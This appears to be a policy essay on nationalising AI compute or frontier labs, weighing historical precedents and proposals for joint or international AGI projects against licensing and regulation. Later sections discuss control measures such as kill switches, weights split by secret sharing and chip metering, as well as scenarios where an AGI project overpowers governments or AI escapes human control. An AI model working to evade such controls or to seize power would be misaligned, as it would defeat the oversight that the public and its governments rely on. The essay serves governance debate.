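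Universities and start-ups that train their own models mainly need chips. According to Lawfare, universities often produce knowledge that anyone can use for free, so they can't sell it to pay for chips. A state that controlled compute could help them directly by allocating them some. One per cent of the compute owned by the five largest American owners would be roughly 300,000 H100 equivalents, about 55 times as many as Britain's Isambard-AI has. Renting that many at $2 an hour each would cost about $5 billion a year.

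Most small AI companies don't train large models. They build products on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and can switch if one supplier raises its prices or copies their product. A merger of the labs would leave them with one American supplier, or with open-weight models that are a few months behind. Khanna thinks that competition matters most among these small companies and that the argument from catastrophic risk barely applies to them.

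## What happened when governments took over an input or an industry?

No country has yet taken control of all its AI compute or all its frontier AI companies, so the evidence comes mostly from other industries. The US government has tried something like both policies. It controlled inputs when it owned all the country's nuclear fuel for 18 years, and when it rationed metals during the Second World War while private companies did the manufacturing. It took over whole industries in the First World War, first the railways and then the telephones.

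### Nuclear fuel, 1946 to 1964

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 moved the wartime bomb programme from the army to a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission. It also made the government the only lawful owner of fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction. *Nuclear Power*, a law review article, notes that this covered future production as well as existing stocks. Companies such as General Electric and Union Carbide ran many of the plants under contract, but they couldn't own the fuel or build their own power reactors. Information about weapons and fissile material was secret from the moment anyone produced it, and passing it on with intent to harm the country could carry the death penalty.

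Congress loosened the monopoly in 1954. The commission could now license private companies to use nuclear materials and to build and run power stations (Department of Energy, *Nuclear Age Timeline*, 1993). Companies also gained access to technical information and wider patent rights, but the commission kept title to the fuel (*Atomic Energy Act 68 Stat 919 (1954)*). For the next ten years private companies ran reactors on state-owned fuel, which is the closest precedent for private AI companies working on state-owned chips.

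The US government gave up its compulsory ownership of nuclear fuel on 26 August 1964. In *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials*, President Lyndon Johnson (1964) called the new law the most significant change to atomic energy legislation since 1954. Companies still needed a licence to hold the fuel, and the state kept the uranium enrichment plants until it privatised them in 1998. A comparable policy for AI would let companies own their chips while the state owned the chip factories.

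Civilian nuclear power started slowly under the monopoly. A commission reactor in Idaho powered four light bulbs in December 1951, but the Soviet Union and Britain connected nuclear stations to their grids before the first large American one opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in December 1957. State ownership may not have been the main reason, since the commission put most of its effort into weapons and submarines, and American power companies had plenty of cheap coal.

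Government ownership of nuclear fuel doesn't seem to have held the industry back much after 1954. The contract usually credited with starting the commercial boom, for the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey, dates from December 1963, eight months before companies could own fuel. The earlier secrecy and the ban on private reactors were probably bigger obstacles.

Secrecy provided less security than its supporters had hoped. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949 with help from spies who had worked inside the Manhattan Project before the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 was passed. Britain had also sent scientists to the project. The Act cut Britain off from American nuclear information, but it tested its own bomb in 1952.

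Secrecy also hid the commission's own conduct. In 1947 an official memo told staff to keep documents on human experiments classified if they might upset the public or lead to lawsuits. In December 1949 workers at the Hanford site released radioactive iodine over Washington State to test ways of detecting Soviet nuclear plants, and the public didn't find out until 1986.

The safety record of government control over nuclear technology is mixed. No terrorist has set off a nuclear weapon, and Sastry and colleagues think national and international controls are probably part of the reason. But an army reactor in Idaho exploded in January 1961 and killed its three operators. In 1965 inspectors found that a fuel plant in Apollo, Pennsylvania, couldn't account for more than 90 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for several bombs. Some of it may have been in pipes and waste, but government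 ownership hadn't ensured that anyone kept proper track of it.

### Where the comparison with compute fails

Sastry and colleagues compare training a model to enriching uranium, because both processes turn a scarce and costly input into something people can use for good or harm. Compute should be easier to control in one respect, because some steps in making advanced chips depend on a single company, while each of the sensitive goods on the main international list of nuclear export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

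In other respects, chips should be harder to control than uranium. Border guards can detect uranium by its radioactivity, which inspectors also use to check what a plant has been doing, but chips give off nothing comparable. Enriched uranium also has few uses, so an inspector can often guess what it is for, whereas a capable model can do thousands of different jobs.

The biggest difference is that someone who downloads a model's weights can skip the expensive training, while someone who steals a bomb design still needs fissile material. That need is why published nuclear science has not given every country a bomb, and it means that controlling uranium still works after a design leaks. Controlling compute becomes much less effective once a model's weights have leaked.

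The government also had a much easier start in 1946. It already owned the whole programme, so it had no private industry to compensate and no ordinary customers to disappoint. Unlike the compute needed for a given level of AI performance, the amount of uranium needed for a bomb does not keep shrinking. The nuclear record is fairly good evidence that a state can own an input for years while private companies use it, but much weaker evidence that such ownership would contain AI.

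### Steel, copper and aluminium, 1943 to 1945

When the United States began to rearm, officials tried to steer production by ranking contracts from A-1 down to the C ratings. A factory had to fill an A-1 order before an A-2 order. *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996) describes how "priorities inflation" undermined this system. Officials rated nearly everything A-1 because nobody wanted the blame for a late project, and contractors gave their suppliers' work the same rating. In November 1941 the government split A-1 into ten grades, and it later added ratings above those. An agency that ranked AI projects would face similar pressure, since every frontier company could claim that its next model was vital to national security.

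The War Production Board, which took charge in January 1942, next tried to approve each manufacturer's purchases of a long list of materials. *Time* reported that this plan failed under its own red tape. In November 1942 Ferdinand Eberstadt, an investment banker who had joined the board, announced a simpler plan. The board's *Controlled Materials Plan* (1942) covered only steel, copper and aluminium, though the board could add other materials. Officials expected that an agency short of metal would also have to cut its demand for labour and everything else.

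Seven government agencies, including the War Department and the navy, told the board how much of each metal they needed. A committee compared their requests with the expected supply and gave each agency an allotment. The agencies divided their allotments among their main contractors, who passed parts on to their suppliers. Each allotment had a number, which buyers gave to the mill with their orders, like a ration ticket. Anyone who cheated risked a year in prison and a $10,000 fine. By August 1943 the number of agencies requesting metal had doubled to 14, according to the U.S. Naval Institute (1943).

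Once the agencies no longer gained by inflating their ratings, they began overstating the tonnages they needed. For the last quarter of 1943 they asked for 19.6 million short tons of carbon steel, when the board expected the mills to make 15.4 million. The board allotted about 16.7 million, and the agencies passed on only 15.9 million of that to contractors. The office that distributed aluminium to aircraft factories also overstated its needs, and at first it didn't cut its production plans when it got less than it had asked for. The board could roughly check such claims against the amount of metal each agency passed on. A compute agency could check more accurately by metering how busy each company kept its chips, though a company could run pointless jobs to protect its share.

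American munitions output rose from $31.6 billion in 1942 to $56.4 billion in 1943, at constant prices, and most historians gave the plan much of the credit. Landon-Lane and Rockoff used monthly figures to show that the plan came too late to deserve it. When the plan became compulsory in July 1943, output had already reached 86 per cent of its wartime peak. Copper production had peaked the month before, and aluminium production peaked in October. They think new factories had needed time to get going, and that generous government contracts drew companies into war work much as gold had drawn miners to California.

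Landon-Lane and Rockoff doubt that output would have fallen without the plan. They argue that a factory with trained workers and reliable suppliers can usually keep up its pace as long as orders continue. But they don't rule out a small benefit. In their statistical tests, the plan's effect on most kinds of munitions was positive but too uncertain to rely on, and they estimate that it could have raised productivity in one group of shipyards by at most 12 per cent.

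Their case against the conventional story is convincing, but it doesn't show that rationing fails in a severe shortage, because the shortage was nearly over by the time this plan was in force. It took eight months to get from announcement to compulsory rationing, and Eberstadt's papers suggest that the hardest part was finding experienced staff willing to move to Washington. That delay is a warning, because the world's AI compute would more than double in eight months at the current rate of growth.

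The board ended the plan on 30 September 1945, about six weeks after Japan's surrender. A successor began in July 1951, during the Korean War, under the Defense Production Act. Before it started, Time magazine reported that the new plan would control steel, copper and aluminium for defence work and leave civilian factories to compete for the rest.

### The railways, 1917 to 1920

The US government took over the railways because they could no longer cope with wartime traffic. Loaded wagons had piled up near the Atlantic ports, and competing companies had little reason to share their tracks and engines. President Woodrow Wilson took control on 28 December 1917 and put his treasury secretary, William McAdoo, in charge, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, Woodrow Wilson seizes the nation's railroads*.

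The federal government rented the railways instead of buying them, under terms that the U.S. Congress (1918) set in March. Financial History (2024) explains that each company received its average operating income for the three years to June 1917, and that the government promised to keep its property in good repair. McAdoo hired experienced railway managers to run the system and told them to set aside loyalty to their old companies.

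The new administration ran the lines as a single network and ordered more than 100,000 wagons built to standard designs. The congestion eased during 1918, but costs rose quickly. Wages went up, and two million employees gained formal recognition of the eight-hour day, according to Claussen's *Railroad Administration, U.S*. McAdoo raised freight rates by about a quarter, but this didn't cover the costs, and taxpayers paid more than $1 billion over the whole period of federal control. Wartime inflation would have raised costs under private management too, so the loss is only a rough measure of how well the government ran the trains. *U.S. Government Seizes Railroads* says the railways worked efficiently and benefited from new construction.

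Railway unions wanted permanent public ownership, and McAdoo asked for five more years of federal control. Congress refused both. The companies got their lines back on 1 March 1920, according to the National Archives' *Guide to Federal Records*, with guaranteed profits for another six months. The companies still owned the property, so Congress could return it without finding buyers.

### The telephones, 1918 to 1919

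The government had a much weaker case for taking over the telephones. *The Wires Go to War* (Janson and Yoo, 2013) reports that officials warned of spies and a possible strike, but Congress acted without an actual emergency. Albert Burleson, the postmaster general, had argued for a state telephone system since 1913. Wilson assured Congress that he would use the power only if telegraph workers went on strike, then used it six days after signing the law. Federal control began on 31 July 1918. The fighting ended less than four months later, but the government kept the network until July 1919.

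Burleson's department didn't know how to run a telephone system. It left the staff of AT&T, the dominant company, in their jobs, and by the end of 1918 Burleson had handed operations to a board made up entirely of industry executives. The contract guaranteed AT&T's usual dividend of $8 a share, and the government paid the company's taxes and took on the business risk.

The takeover also reduced competition. Burleson thought rival telephone systems were wasteful and approved 34 mergers between companies competing in the same places. Janson and Yoo argue that this helped AT&T regain a monopoly that an earlier antitrust settlement had restrained. A state takeover of AI could likewise strengthen the largest company instead of weakening it.

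Customers paid roughly $50 million more through higher local and long-distance charges, although Burleson also introduced much cheaper calls at night. In April 1919 a strike spread through New England, and he declared that government employees had no right to strike. Public anger over the higher charges made the system harder to keep. Janson and Yoo also conclude that governments struggle to run industries with fast-changing technology and a constant need for new capital. Frontier AI fits that description better than most industries do.

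### Public models and public compute today

Switzerland has built a public model without taking over any company. In September 2025 two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a model with public weights, training code and data sources. Its technical report says training the larger version, with 70 billion parameters, took about 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP on up to 4,096 chips. By Epoch AI's estimate, xAI used about 75 times as much compute to train Grok 4, which it had released two months earlier.

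In its developers' own tests, the basic version of Apertus roughly matched Meta's Llama 3.1 model of the same size on general knowledge and reasoning. Meta had trained that model with a similar amount of compute and published it in July 2024. The version of Apertus tuned for conversation did much worse than leading private open-weight models at mathematics and programming. The basic version's results suggest that a public team can get about as much from its chips in basic training as a private company did a year earlier. They are little evidence of whether the same team could run a frontier laboratory, because it didn't have as many chips as one.

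India is supplying compute to private developers instead. In April 2025 the government chose Sarvam AI to build a national language model and promised it 4,096 H100 chips for six months. At 40 per cent utilisation, those chips could perform about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP in that time, roughly a twentieth of the compute estimated for Grok 4. Sarvam presented two models in February 2026, the larger with 105 billion parameters. If the state takes a small stake in exchange for the chips, the public will share in any success, but it is too early to say whether taxpayers will get a good return.

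China's government intervenes in both compute and companies, with uneven results. A 2022 plan directed new data centres to eight regional hubs, partly to use cheap power in the west. Local governments and investors then built too many data centres in the wrong places. In March 2025, MIT Technology Review cited Chinese media reports that up to 80 per cent of the new capacity was idle.

Officials also encouraged the AI company DeepSeek to train on Chinese-made Huawei chips. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the attempt failed, that DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training, and that its next model came out late. The policy may still prove worthwhile if it helps Huawei improve its chips.

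DeepSeek is poor evidence for state planning, because it grew out of a private hedge fund that had bought its own chips. The Chinese government has still found ways to control DeepSeek's staff and other AI researchers. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that officials had told leading AI researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they might reveal secrets. Being able to restrict researchers' movements gives the government less need to own the companies that employ them.

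### How much can so few cases prove?

The four American cases differ in almost everything except that war, or preparation for war, prompted them.

| Case | What the state controlled | Who did the work | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fuel | Ownership of all fissile material | Contractors, then also licensed companies | 18 years |
| Controlled Materials Plan | Allocation of three metals | Private manufacturers | About two and a half years |
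| Railways | Operation of the companies | Experienced railway managers | 26 months |
| Telephones | Operation of the companies | The companies' own managers | 12 months |

These cases are also famous, which makes them a poor sample, because people remember dramatic takeovers better than dull ones that worked. In 1976, for example, Congress created Conrail, a freight railway, from several bankrupt companies. It lost money for years and needed about $7 billion of federal support, but it became profitable and the government sold it to the public in 1987. Someone who studied Conrail instead of the First World War railways might think much better of public ownership, especially of companies that had already failed, which is what Schneier and Sanders propose for AI.

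Four cases are too few for a count of successes and failures to mean anything, so it is more useful to look for problems that had the same cause each time and ask whether that cause is present in AI. In all four cases, the government depended on industry's own people because it had too few experts. It would also depend on the staff of a frontier AI company, probably even more heavily. Claimants exaggerated their needs whenever officials handed out something scarce, and there is no reason to think AI companies would be more honest about how many chips they need.

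None of these cases involved a technology that might soon think for its owners, so they can't show how dangerous a state monopoly on AI would be. They also only weakly support the idea that control of an input is easier to undo than control of producers. The government could end the metal plan with a simple order because nobody had lost any property, but it owned nuclear fuel for much longer than it ran the railways. The laws mattered more than the type of asset. Congress tied federal control of the railways and telephones to the end of the war, whereas the 1946 Act set no date for giving up the fuel.

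## Could a government combine the two, or do without both?

A government could take over one stage of AI development and leave the rest to companies. Several proposals would give the largest training runs to a single public or international body with its own compute, and let private companies build on the results. That body would usually have the strongest model before anyone else, so each plan needs a way to keep the body within its limits. A government could also own neither chips nor models and rely instead on licences, audits and lawsuits.

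### A project that only trains models

A comment under an online copy of Hadshar and Davidson's note for Forethought describes a "Pre-Training Project". Pre-training is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text and other data. Post-training is the later stage that turns that model into an assistant or an agent. The project would pre-train models, test them for catastrophic risks, and do only as much post-training as those jobs required. More than five private companies would then adapt the models, build products around them, check the safety of each use and sell access.

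This would give the country some of the benefits of a merger without a monopoly seller. Only the project could increase the effective compute used in pre-training, so it would have no domestic competitor to race. It couldn't charge monopoly prices or spend profits on lobbying, because it would have nothing to sell to the public. The comment concedes that nobody yet knows whether such limits would hold.

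The limits leave a large gap, because the project could still make agents that do AI research. Those agents might be the most powerful systems in the country, and only the project would have them. The companies could also keep racing each other in post-training, which now matters a lot, as OpenAI's work on GPT-5 suggests. To stop that race as well, the government would have to license the companies' chips.

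If the project shared the models by giving the companies the weights, spies would have at least six more targets. The project could instead let the companies use the models only on its own servers, but it could then cut off any company that criticised it.

The companies might notice if the project kept its best work back, but they might not want to complain because their whole business would depend on the project. A better check would be for a separate compute authority to own the data centres, meter the project's use and shut the project down if it broke its rules. The government would then control both compute and models, but no single agency would. This would do little good if the president could dismiss the heads of both agencies. The authority would also need inspectors inside the project, because metering compute reveals little about what a model is doing.

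### Belfield's allied partnership

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that the United States build frontier models with companies and democratic allies, such as Britain, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. The partnership would follow the example of the F-35 fighter programme, in which Lockheed Martin leads the work and allied governments share the cost in return for access. Belfield acknowledges that the F-35 programme is notorious for delays and overspending.

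As a pilot, the partners would order the next generation of AI chips in advance, build a cluster in the United States protected by American security agencies, and train one frontier model. If the pilot went well, they would build a larger cluster every year or two. Chip makers would eventually sell their newest products to the partnership first, and perhaps to nobody else. Private companies could still legally train frontier models, but they would have to wait for the partnership's used chips. Belfield's plan therefore depends on control of compute as much as on shared ownership of models.

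Customers might use the models on the partnership's servers. Alternatively, the partnership could send the weights to licensed companies or public agencies in each member country, which would adapt them and sell access. Belfield compares this to a central plant that enriches uranium for many power stations, with inspectors monitoring both the plant and the power stations.

He ranks the partnership against private and national projects on seven criteria, with 1 as the best.

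| Criterion | Private | National | Allied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate: people accept it as fair, and it shares the benefits widely | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe: it tests systems rigorously before using them | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Non-adversarial: it avoids a harmful race | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful: it is unlikely to provoke a conflict | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Not prone to misuse by whoever runs it | 2 | 3 | 1 |
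| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

These are one researcher's judgements, offered as a contribution to a debate. If all seven criteria mattered equally, the allied project would win easily, with the lowest total at 10 against 16 for each of the others. But feasibility matters more than the other criteria, because an allied project that never forms can't be safe or peaceful.

Belfield expects the US government to make the final decisions. Allies could object or leave, and the threat to leave would give them some influence because the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea supply essential parts of the chip industry. But a departing ally could withhold only future chips and equipment, because the installed chips and the model would all be in the United States. Allies would therefore have much less influence after the project succeeded than before.

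Allies and investors might at least notice trouble early, because they would demand information before they paid for anything. American officials, by contrast, hid the Manhattan Project's funding from Congress, the vice-president and most of the Cabinet. Belfield also wants strong oversight by Congress and the courts, which suggests he doesn't expect the allies to restrain Washington by themselves.

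### Kill switches and divided weights

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* gives other countries more direct ways to intervene. It models the project on Intelsat, which governments founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to build AGI. Any other training run above 10^27 FLOP in a member country would need the project's approval.

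The United States would hold 52 per cent of the shares and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would go to countries in good standing, and other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23 per cent. Votes would be proportional to shares, so the United States could make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model or which company to hire, would need two-thirds of the votes.

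That safeguard is weaker than it looks, because companies' shares would carry no votes. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent, only 77 per cent of the shares would vote, and the American portion would be

52 ÷ 77 ≈ 67.5 per cent.

The United States would then have a two-thirds majority by itself. In Forethought's summary of the plan, major decisions also need the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, which would solve the problem, but the draft treaty omits this condition. The treaty's list of major decisions doesn't include starting a training run, although the project's general safety policy would need two-thirds of the votes.

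The physical safeguards would matter more than the votes. The leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches in the data centres, half of which would be in the United States. The project would also encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders, perhaps with Shamir's secret sharing. In the simplest version of this method, the secret key is the point where a straight line crosses an axis, and each country receives a different point on the line. A country learns nothing about the key from its own point, but any two countries can combine their points to draw the line and find the key. A more complicated curve can require six countries out of nine, or any other number.

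Dividing the weights would protect them in storage, but to run a model, someone has to put them back together on working chips, and whoever controls those chips might copy them. The kill switches have a similar weakness, because those in American data centres would have to work even if American soldiers were guarding the building. Forethought doubts that Washington would accept the switches. It suggests that each founder could instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy its share. That would be easier to enforce, but it would leave the American chips running.

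Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) explains why these details could matter so much. If AI began to improve itself very quickly, the first project to build AGI might soon be able to overpower every government. Its board would then decide what happened to the world. A private company is the least likely to reach that position, because its government is far stronger at first and could step in. A national project would have no stronger authority above it at home, though foreign governments could threaten war or withhold chip-making equipment.

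A coalition would bring many of those foreign governments inside the project, leaving fewer outsiders able to restrain it. Forethought still prefers a coalition of democracies to a single government, because the other members could resist if one of them became authoritarian. That is a reasonable hope, but it depends on the other members having real power over the project, and the voting rules would give most of that power to the United States. Forethought would make the arrangement temporary, with new terms due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first, but the people running a project powerful enough to govern the world might not agree to them.

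Forethought is tentative about all this. Since first drafting the plan, its author has become less sure that an international project is desirable, partly because the gains from AI improving its own software may be fairly modest.

### A partnership without Washington or Beijing

In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Abecassis, Barry and colleagues propose a partnership that excludes both the United States and China. They call its members "bridge powers", meaning countries with useful talent, data and chips but too little of each to compete alone. They worry less about a runaway AI project than about depending on models that a foreign government could restrict or switch off.

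The members would pool their resources in a few main sites, and appointed managers would run the partnership under the members' supervision. The founders would decide whether to license the models, publish them or run them centrally. Private companies would build products on the models.

The partnership would start well behind. The European Union plans to have five large AI data centres by 2027, each with more than 100,000 chips. The total, more than 500,000, is far fewer than OpenAI was already using at the end of 2025. Abecassis and his colleagues reply that clever design can make up some of the gap. They also point out that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. The 87 include people who moved to America years ago and may not want to leave.

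This partnership would be the least likely of the four to abuse its power, mainly because it probably wouldn't have the strongest model. American and Chinese developers would still compete with it, and its members' businesses could buy from them instead. For the same reason, it couldn't make anyone else slow down.

| Plan | Who owns the compute? | Who holds the weights? | Who may sell services? | Who can stop a training run? |
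|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-Training Project | Presumably the project, or a separate authority | The project, and perhaps private companies | Private companies | The project and whoever monitors it |
| Allied partnership | The partnership, in the United States | The partnership, and perhaps licensees | The partnership or its licensees | Mainly the US government |
| "Intelsat for AGI" | The project, half of it in the United States | The project, with parts in each founding country | The project, or companies it chooses | The United States by vote, other founders by kill switch |
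| Bridge-power partnership | The member states, jointly | The founders would decide | Probably licensed companies | The founders would decide |

### What exists without public ownership

The case for taking neither asset is that a government with enough authority over AI companies can protect most of the public's interests without owning them. Regulation would also keep the companies competing and the regulator independent of them, and it would cost far less than buying either asset. How convincing this is depends on how strict the rules are, and in the United States they are still weak.

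The main federal measure is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, along with OpenAI's president, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder, whose companies own much of the compute, attended but didn't sign. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

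Each company promised four layers of control. It will monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, and an internal team will check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor will assess both, and an independent board committee will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the government won't appoint a common auditor and that the accord sets no single testing method.

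Listed companies have their accounts checked in much the same way. In 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal, Congress created a public board to inspect auditors. The AI accord has no such board, so a company could choose a lenient auditor and outsiders might not know. But even a weak audit might have helped OpenAI before July. A competent auditor could have asked what happened after an alert and learned that staff could decide to carry on testing.

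Some US states have binding rules. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents, usually within 15 days, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Illinois has an audit law for frontier developers. Mandatory audits are clearly better than voluntary ones, but their value depends on what the auditor may see and whether a bad report has consequences. Congress could override these state laws.

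The European Union has stronger powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Developers of the largest ones must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents, examine a model, order changes, withdraw the model from the European market, and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of $50 billion could owe $1.5 billion. But the Commission can't stop a training run in Texas, and withdrawal would do little about a powerful model that a company used only for its own research.

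### What stricter rules would add

Belfield describes how ordinary regulation could grow into licensing. Companies would first notify the government of a large training run, later submit evidence that it was safe, and eventually wait for permission. Regulators could also require similar approval before a model's release. To check data centres, they could send randomly chosen chips a cryptographic puzzle with a deadline. A chip busy with a secret training run might answer late, which would alert the auditor without revealing the customer's data.

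Security is one area where rules can work better than promises. RAND defines five levels of protection for model weights, and in 2024 no company had reached the third, which should keep out criminal gangs and disloyal employees. The higher levels needed against foreign states might mean windowless offices, limits on travel and questions about employees' finances and private lives. A company that imposed these measures alone would lose staff to its competitors. American law also generally forbids employers from rejecting non-citizens unless the government requires it. A government rule covering every frontier company would deal with both problems.

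Such a licence comes close to nationalising compute, because Belfield would let companies gather large numbers of advanced chips only if they followed the rules. But unlike allocation, it would let any company that met the safety conditions buy as many chips as it could afford.

Anthropic and OpenAI could withdraw their invitations to outside evaluators, but a licence could make the evaluators' access permanent. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already keeps resident inspectors at American nuclear power stations, and they can walk through the plant without waiting for an annual audit.

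Liability would give companies a financial reason to be careful, but it works badly for the largest disasters. Suppose a $1.5 trillion company is considering a project with a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion. The company can't lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss is only $1.5 billion, and it has no financial reason to worry about the other 85 per cent. Compulsory insurance would help with smaller accidents, but no insurer could cover damage on this scale. A lawsuit also comes too late if the harm is irreversible, which is the main argument for requiring a licence.

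In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) reject light regulation. They work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects AI development to end in human extinction unless governments change course. They think light regulation can't last, because governments will want more control once AI becomes important to their armed forces and economies. They also expect developers to publish models that help terrorists make biological weapons, and doubt that defences could keep up.

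Yet Barnett and Scher don't want nationalisation either. They rate a US national project as high-risk for loss of control, war and lasting authoritarian rule, and low-risk only for misuse. They rate light regulation as high-risk for loss of control and misuse, and medium-risk for war and lasting authoritarian rule. They prefer an "off switch", the legal and technical means to halt dangerous AI work worldwide. Much of it would consist of monitoring and restricting chips, and a government could build its part of the switch without owning any chips or models. If Barnett and Scher are right about the danger, that is a reason for very strict control of compute, but not for the state to build frontier models itself.

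Strict licensing could meet the safety aims that lead many people to support nationalisation. It could let the government block a dangerous training run, see test results before release and require proper security. Companies would still compete in every other way, but common rules would reduce the pressure on them to skip tests. Taxes could give the public a share of the profits. The voluntary accord guarantees neither these safety benefits nor a public share of the profits.

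Licensing would not let the government direct a company's research or replace the people who run it, though the government could still pay for neglected work through contracts and prizes. Regulation also would not pool the companies' chips for one model, which supporters of a state project want for the race with China. It would not satisfy people who object to private ownership itself.
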